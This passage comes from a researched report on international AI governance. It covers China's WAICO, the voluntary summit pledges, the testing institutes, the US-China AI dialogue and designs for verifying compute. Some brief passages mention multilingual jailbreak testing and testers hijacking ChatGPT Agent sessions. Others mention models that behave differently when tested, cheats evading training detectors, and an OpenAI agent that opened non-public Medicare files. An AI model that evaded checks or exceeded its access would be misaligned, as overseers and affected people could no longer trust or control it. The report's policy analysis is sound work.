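China presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries that want a say in AI and a share of its benefits. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a step towards closing the digital divide through "extensive consultation". Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

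China can easily offer the models, since its companies release many that anyone may download. Computing power is harder to offer because the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips since 2022. Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI in his speech, but WAICO cannot lift the American controls. Much of any computing power China supplied through it would therefore probably have to come from Chinese hardware, such as the large system Huawei displayed at the conference.

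Sceptics see WAICO as a way for China to extend its influence. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they would find it difficult to argue with Chinese engineers in a standards committee.

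A hospital in Zambia could benefit from a free Chinese model and trained staff, whatever Beijing's motives. China's influence would become a problem if the hospital later wanted to change supplier and found that only Chinese products met WAICO's standards. Published standards that any company can meet would reduce that risk, so WAICO's first technical guidelines should be better evidence of the risk than speeches from either side.

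### What membership and time could change

Neither treaty has brought the United States and China under common rules. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention, but China has not. Because China is outside the Council and took no part in the negotiations, it can join only once the convention is in force, and only if every party consents to inviting it. WAICO includes China and claims to be open to any state, but the United States has shown no wish to join an organisation that China started.

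WAICO has little to show after five months, but it would be unfair to call it a failure for that, since the IAEA's first inspection rules came four years after its Statute took effect. WAICO's Council could probably create a working group on testing models or reporting accidents without amending the agreement, and members could decide to fund it.

The Council of Europe convention's limits are easier to judge because they are written into its text. More ratifications would bring it into force and start the reporting, and might give some national regulators powers they now lack. But even if all 21 signatories ratified it, the convention would not apply to military AI or give international inspectors the right to enter data centres.

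## AI summit pledges, company reporting and the network of testing institutes

Most of the promises governments and companies have made about advanced AI since 2023 are voluntary. Many came from four international summits, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Others came from the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and from talks between the United States and China. None of them needed ratification, so they could take effect at once, but the governments and companies that made them can drop them just as quickly.

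### What became of the summit promises

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The table tracks the more specific promises from each summit.

| Summit | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | A shared scientific report on AI risks | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
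| Bletchley | Government tests of leading models before release | Britain and the United States test some models, if the company agrees |
| Seoul | Governments to propose common risk thresholds by the Paris summit | No common thresholds at Paris |
| Seoul | Companies to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit | 12 of 20 companies by March 2025 |
| Paris | $2.5 billion over five years for Current AI, which funds public-interest AI | $400 million at the launch |
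| New Delhi | Companies to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | No deadline or agreed measure of success |

The scientific report is the clearest success. It needed only funding from one government and a group of scientists willing to write it. Yoshua Bengio led about 100 experts, 30 countries nominated advisers, and Britain supplied the secretariat.

Testing before release depended on the companies and started slowly. Ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers backed the idea at Bletchley, but China did not. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute early access to their models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

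The promise about thresholds mattered more for any future agency, because inspectors need thresholds to check models against. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out when a model's risks become severe enough to require action, for instance when it could help someone make a chemical weapon. The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds, so each company still sets its own.

By then the hosts' priorities had changed. The Paris declaration concentrated on access, sustainability and jobs, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A year later, both joined China in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which required even less of them. The companies' New Delhi commitments also required little. Anthropic, for example, had already been publishing data for a year on how people use its models.

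### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu AI of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before training them. It also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme case, if it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. The companies chose their own thresholds and did not need anyone's approval for them.

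METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still counted 12 that December. Zhipu and the leading French developer, Mistral, were among the companies without one. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit. The company promised a final version within three months but took six.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored only 52 per cent. It is debatable whether a five-year-old technology should meet standards that other industries developed over decades, but the 52 per cent figure is harder to dismiss because it shows how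 much every company left out.

It is also hard to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, examined seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities. Other researchers scored 16 companies on earlier pledges the companies had made to the White House in 2023, and the average score was just over half the maximum. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have good security that it prefers not to describe.

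The Seoul commitments give no one the authority to settle a dispute over whether a company has broken them. One such dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first summary of the safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further.

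### The pledge to pause

Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first check that relaxing them did not raise the overall risk much, and that it would announce any such change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge that had been in its policy since 2023 to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It promised more reporting instead, including regular assessments of the risks its models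 pose and a published plan for reducing them.

The argument has some force, since one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. But the condition removes the pledge in a close race, which is exactly when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. It also fits poorly with the Seoul text, which has no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. More reporting is useful because it lets outsiders see how Anthropic judges its own risks, but it does not show what level of risk would make the company stop.

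### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its 11 actions include testing models throughout their development, securing them against theft and working towards sharing information about incidents.

The OECD, which also counts climate finance, turned the code into a questionnaire. It opened for answers in February 2025. Companies describe what they do under seven headings:

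- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about their systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- research on safety
- wider benefits for people and the world

Twenty organisations reported in the first round. About seven were Japanese, including NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. The list also included a South Korean preparatory school, which suggests that the OECD does little to screen participants for relevance.

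Most of the questions ask how a company does something, so the answers are in prose and hard to compare. The OECD analysed them in September 2025 and found that large technology companies tended to use more advanced methods for testing their models, and that few other organisations had tools for tracing AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and companies can leave out awkward details or stop reporting altogether.

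The Hiroshima framework is therefore transparency reporting. As with the annual reports under the biological weapons ban, nobody checks what is submitted, but the Hiroshima reports are all public.

### The institutes that test models

Governments have done most of their own checking through AI safety institutes, which are state bodies with technical staff. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, in San Francisco, ten members launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to cooperate on research, common testing methods, guidance, and help for countries with less expertise. China was not a member.

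The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether different institutes would get the same results. The tests covered academic knowledge, the ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in procedure affected the scores.

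Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers used more than 6,000 prompts to try to obtain material such as private information or help with a crime. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The institutes also used another AI model to grade the answers and found that it made enough mistakes that people needed to check its grading.

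The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The most useful findings were again about testing methods. An agent's score depended on settings such as how many attempts the testers allowed.

The institutes have made a real start on checking that different testing laboratories measure the same thing, a check that nuclear inspection also depends on. Their first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the testers did not need any company's permission. The exercises therefore did not show that the network could get into an AI company's laboratory to examine a model before its release.

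Individual institutes have had that access by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the British institute has worked with several developers. In 2025 American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a known method of hijacking agents, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A government tester's finding had changed what a company did, and evidence of that kind is hard to find in the records of much older bodies. However, OpenAI decided which products the testers saw and when.

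Funding is also uneven. At the San Francisco launch, governments and foundations pledged just over $11 million for research on AI-generated content. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The United States offered $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for a broader programme in poorer countries, but the Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025. The network has no assessed contributions, and each member pays for its own institute. Britain's has had about £66 million a year, several times the budget of the American one.

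The institutes have changed their names and to some extent their aims. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said it would focus on crime and national security and leave out bias and free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed "under the guise of national security". In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

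The changes were less drastic than they sounded, since both institutes kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. But they show how much the institutes' work depends on whoever governs the host country. A new president can change an institute's mission with a press release, but changing the IAEA's Statute would be much harder.

### An intruder in the Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how well these arrangements work when an accident crosses a border. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

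At least ten weeks therefore passed between the intrusion and the warning. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 10 to 40 days before telling Australia, depending on when in August it found out. A company may need a few days to establish what its agent did and whose files it opened. It is hard to see why it would need weeks to send a first warning, which could have said that the details were still uncertain.

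Australia had no right to be told, even though it and the United States both belonged to the network of institutes, and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. Under the Seoul text, companies are meant to share sensitive information with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", which for OpenAI is the US government. The Hiroshima code sets no deadline for sharing information about incidents and doesn't specify which government should receive it. The network's mission covers science and testing and does not include an emergency service. By contrast, the convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl requires a state to immediately notify the countries at risk.

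Domestic law might not have filled the gap. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but the reports go to the state's emergency office. The definition also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an incident in which an agent only reads files may fall outside it.

A strict reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Such deadlines normally run from when a company discovers an incident, and at least a month passed before OpenAI knew about this one. To catch it earlier, OpenAI would have had to keep complete records of what its agents did and review them promptly. Any international reporting rule would need to cover those records too. Otherwise, a company that monitored its agents badly would have less to report than a careful one.

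### The United States and China open a channel

An incident between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could be much more dangerous. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent found inside sensitive infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack.

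China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts the two governments issued. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be "in November".

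Neither of those texts defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that it could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an agent or a financial market crash, and asked who would sit at each end of the line. If nobody settles these questions beforehand, officials may spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it counts as an incident.

Discussing his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

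Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

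The statement is notable because the UN panel and the Council of Europe convention both exclude military AI. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also not said what makes an operation "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. Outsiders would find the promise almost impossible to check, because a missile launch looks the same whether a person or a machine decided on it.

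Whether the two governments held the exchange promised for November depends partly on what counts as an exchange. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). If the Shenzhen summit was that meeting, they kept their promise. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that they had set the next round of the dialogue itself for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant list. It is unclear whether that session took place.

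A quarrel over chips or minerals could also easily interrupt the AI talks, because they have been running through the trade negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. One advantage of using the trade channel is that He and Bessent meet often anyway.

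In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the Chinese and American governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Seoul commitments dealt with the same subject, but governments can make such requirements binding. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

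### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges can reasonably point to their speed. The first 16 companies accepted the Seoul commitments the day they were announced, while the Council of Europe's convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. The pledges also apply directly to companies. American and Chinese developers signed the same text in Seoul, while neither of the two AI treaties has both governments' signatures. The UN Global Dialogue brings those governments together, but it has produced no commitments for companies.

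Pledges also let people try out rules before anyone has to enforce them. In 2023 hardly anyone knew what a safety framework for an AI model should contain. By 2025 there were a dozen to compare, and legislators could see which parts were workable. California's law now requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar commitment. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is backed by binding rules in the EU's AI Act.

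Legislators probably would not have got this far so quickly without the companies' earlier work. But the pledges have been weakest when keeping them might mean falling behind a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competitors as a reason for loosening theirs, which is an argument for rules that bind all developers at once.

California's law only partly provides such rules. The state can punish a company that ignores its published framework, but the company still decides how much risk the framework allows. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Those terms would have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

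## What an AI inspectorate could check, and which designs fit

Inspectors could eventually establish how a country trained and used its largest AI models, but many of the tools they would need don't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published before formal peer review, bases this conclusion on a review of the research and interviews with 18 experts. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Projects of that size need large buildings, a lot of electricity and many staff, which inspectors can look for.

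Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it claims and that those models pass the required tests. They would also have to confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work and that no large data centre was undeclared. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so even excellent tests of declared models would achieve little if a country could train another model in secret.

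| What inspectors would check | What the developer or state would declare | How they could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, serial number and location | Look for a random sample and compare the list with factory records | Chips nobody declared |
| Data centres | Site, power supply and number of chips | Satellite images and visits | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Code, data and amount of computing | Rerun a part and compare the total with power use | A run hidden inside other work |
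| Model tests | Results and test conditions | Repeat the tests on the same model | A model that behaves differently when tested |
| Deployment | Which model serves users, and on what scale | Compare samples of its output with the declared model | Copies running elsewhere |

Even perfect checks would not show that the rules were sensible. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of weapons knowledge, but scientists would still have to work out whether the limit was low enough.

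### From the chip to the whistleblower

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One is the chip itself, whose security features could keep a record of the programs it ran that nobody could alter unnoticed. Some chips already have versions of these features to protect customers' data. Such records could leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust hardware that a rival might have designed with a backdoor.

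Two other sources are devices outside the chip. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure signals such as power use. Engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing data centres without replacing millions of chips.

With these devices, inspectors could check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer would save regular snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two snapshots at random, rerun it and see whether they arrived at the second snapshot. They would also compare the total computing that all the declared work should have needed with the amount that sensor readings suggest the chips did, since a large gap could mean a hidden run.

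To protect trade secrets, the rerun could take place on a small group of computers that both sides had examined and secured, and inspectors might learn only whether the results matched. This method still has unsolved problems, because chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, and a cheat could design code or data to make a false record pass.

The remaining sources are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. These need little new technology, so governments could start using them soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Iran's record suggests taking these sources seriously, since exiles and spies found its secret enrichment plants before the IAEA did.

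### What researchers have shown so far

Model testing is the most advanced of these checks, because British and American government staff already do it when companies let them. Checks on how companies use their chips are much less mature. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the technical methods for these checks until researchers made substantial progress.

Some of that progress came in 2026, from work on power measurements. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results many thousands of times, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm. In the paper's tests, the detector caught most disguised long training runs within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach,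 using the current that feeds each chip. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips that include periods of training hidden inside the declared work of answering users.

These experiments make it more plausible that inspectors could tell training from other work without reading a company's code. But a government planning to cheat would have months to study the detector and practise evading it, so the method needs testing by people trying hard to defeat it before a treaty relies on it.

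Other proposals are still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that would make a coded, time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If challenged later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The device would not check whether the work was allowed.

Chip registration is simpler in principle, since factories already give chips serial numbers, but no international register exists. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to estimate which country a chip is in. Installing it is optional, so it would not help much against an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location.

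On-site inspection could begin with people the companies already admit. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that American law require "embedded assessors", independent experts with the same access as a company's staff, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These assessors could notice shortcuts that no power meter would detect. But under American law they would presumably answer to American authorities or licensed auditors, which would do little to reassure China.

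### A balance sheet for chips

Some simple arithmetic shows what counting chips could achieve. Suppose a treaty restricts training runs that use 10^26 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 of these per second, a 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips:

Chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 32,000

If countries have declared 10 million chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of them, 100,000 are missing, which is enough for three such runs at once.

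Inspectors could easily discover that chips were missing because, unlike plutonium in the pipes of a reprocessing plant, chips are separate, numbered objects. If 1 per cent were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. To detect a loss of only 32,000 chips with the same confidence, they would need to look for about 930.

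Explaining the loss would be much harder. Chips fail, and owners scrap, resell and misplace them. If ordinary losses came to 1 per cent a year, inspectors would always find chips missing, even if no one cheated. A treaty might therefore have to require owners to keep failed chips until inspectors had counted them.

Public records are currently less complete than in the example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips like those in the example could carry out about 30 of the restricted runs at once. Most of the unaccounted-for chips are probably in ordinary use by owners outsiders have not identified,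 and inspectors with access to sales records should be able to trace more of them.

### How small a data centre can hide

Inspectors could also look for buildings that might house missing chips. A site with 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those of a supermarket or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

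The table applies the arithmetic above to the training limits in four draft agreements that they compare, assuming 1 kilowatt per chip.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Chips for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the strictest draft | 320 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 | Ban in another draft | 3,200 | 3 MW | Unlikely |
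| 10^26 | The example above | 32,000 | 32 MW | Usually, unless disguised |
| 10^27 | Ban in two looser drafts | 320,000 | 320 MW | Very likely |

The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to enforce against hidden sites. A cheat could also use a smaller site by taking longer. If the 10^26 run took a year instead of 90 days, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 8 MW, below the size the software could recognise.

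Distributed training has a similar effect. A developer could split the 32,000 chips among four sites of 8,000 each and link them over a network. Training normally requires very fast connections between chips, but newer methods need less communication, which makes such a split more practical. Inspectors might find one site and mistake it for an ordinary business.

Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs. If they cut it to a tenth, the 100,000 missing chips in the example could train about 31 equally capable models at once instead of three. Governments would have to lower the limit to keep up, and each reduction would bring many more sites under suspicion. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000.

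Copied model weights do not show up in the balance, because copying leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the store. Running the copy for a few people also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt weights so that only approved chips could run them, but that would not help with models already released for anyone to download.

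### What nuclear and arms control inspectors can teach

Some IAEA methods would transfer to AI more easily than others. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools, asking how difficult each would be technically, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three in detail:

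- **A database of public information: high feasibility.** The IAEA's own database takes in new material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could do the same for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reporting: medium feasibility.** Developers already publish accounts of their models and could add incident reports or details of outside audits, if they were willing.
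- **Hardware inventories: low feasibility.** Data centres would submit confidential lists of their chips and other equipment, as nuclear plants list their material.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, and are a poor guide to how much it would reveal. Epoch AI's work shows the limits of public information, since it had located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. An inventory would be much more useful for the chip balance. Krawec rates it low mainly because no central body has the power to demand one, but advocates of an "IAEA for AI" propose creating such a body.

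Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to see who does the inspecting. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and inspectors from an institution did so in 5 per cent. In treaties with more members, institutional inspectors were used in 47 per cent of cases. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate.

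The figures come from a two-day research event. They describe what governments chose and do not show which inspectors caught more cheats. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had no institutional inspectors. The historical pattern makes a new inspectorate a natural choice for a treaty with many members, but it does not show that such a treaty needs one.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

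Uranium and plutonium emit radiation regardless of their intended use, but chips give no comparable sign of their purpose, and the same ones can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than identifying a banned substance. Power measurements may show that someone is training a model, but inspectors would have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

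Another objection to inspections is that private companies build most leading models and guard their code closely. Private ownership need not rule inspections out, since chemical companies accepted inspectors once managed access protected their trade secrets. But an AI inspector might need access to the model itself, which is often the company's most valuable asset.

AI also changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that its capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The chemical inspection rules of 1997, by contrast, still largely work because the weapons have not changed much. Members of an AI treaty could update technical details by vote, as under the ozone treaty, but negotiators would still need to settle inspectors' powers in the AI treaty itself.

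Pay would be a practical problem. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service, usually to seven years. An AI agency could use ordinary technicians and auditors to check serial numbers, seals and power meters. But 50 specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, more than half the OPCW's budget.

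Supporters of the comparison reply that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies supply the high-speed memory the chips need. Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that this concentration makes chip supply much easier to monitor than nuclear supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips will probably remain impractical for the next few years.

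This is a good argument for registering new chips now, but registration does not help inspectors find chips already sold. It also depends on the main suppliers cooperating. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors will need Beijing's permission to count the chips made there.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes heavy American and Chinese investment in AI to its potential to increase a state's power. Governments that see AI this way may refuse limits even if better verification technology let inspectors check them perfectly.

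### What Iran suggests about warning time

Brundage uses Iran to show that even a trusted inspectorate may not prevent a conflict. Governments broadly accepted the IAEA's main findings, but Iran was still bombed. Governments also disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not settle by measuring uranium. Similarly, an AI agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but miss a company's decision to switch off an important safeguard.

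The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so governments would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though nobody knows whether the worst ones could happen that fast.

Even a slower violation could be complete before governments agreed on a response. In the fifteen months that the IAEA's board took to report Iran to the Security Council, a developer could complete five consecutive 90-day training runs. Detecting a violation within a day would help only if governments had already agreed who could order a pause.

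Wasil draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He expects compliance with any agreement to vary as governments change, but thinks an AI treaty could still be worthwhile if it gave researchers a few decades to learn how to control advanced systems. By that standard, the Iran deal would have been useful for the years when it worked. But a temporary limit on AI would have less lasting benefit if a country could improve its algorithms during those years and catch up soon after leaving.

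### A central inspectorate

The most demanding design would give one international body direct access to data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to declare what their chips were doing and let a central body arrange for computations to be rerun to check those declarations. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models for users but not train a large new one. A country could keep using its chips as long as inspectors could supervise them, which gives it some reason to join.

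Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an agency to oversee frontier AI, along with mandatory risk assessments before release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The agency would mainly inspect the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power.

The treaty data could support a different choice from the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues make, because there would be only two countries to inspect at first. The United States and China might prefer to inspect each other, as most pairs of countries have done. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched the lorries leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. American and Chinese teams could similarly count the chips entering and leaving each other's largest data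 centres.

Mutual inspection would leave other countries dependent on what the two powers chose to tell them, whereas an international agency could publish its findings and inspect other countries too. But two governments could agree on a small trial at a few sites without waiting for a worldwide treaty, and the trial would show whether the equipment worked against a real rival.

### Auditing the regulators, as in aviation

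An international body could instead check whether each government regulates its own AI companies properly. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested certifying countries, drawing on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and finance. Countries could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to export chips to them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has carried out compulsory safety audits of its members since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for correcting problems. They do not certify individual airlines or aircraft. Countries' average score rose from about 60 per cent in the early 2010s to nearly 70 per cent a decade later.

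An audit can have serious consequences, mainly because other countries act on the results. In 2015 ICAO raised a "significant safety concern" about how Thailand licensed its airlines, and several countries restricted new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand set up a new regulator and reassessed its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. An AI regulator might respond to similar pressure if poor audit results stopped its country's companies from selling abroad.

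A regulator can score well in an audit and still make bad decisions. The United States scored around 90 per cent in its 2007 audit. Its regulator later left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing and approved the aircraft with a flawed flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI audit could likewise find that a country's testing institute is well staffed but miss a dangerous model that the institute had approved. Auditors of AI regulators would therefore need to re-examine a sample of the approved models.

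### A blacklist, as in finance

Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford University's AI governance initiative, published a newer version of the proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) wants an AI standards body modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). G7 leaders created the FATF in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering.

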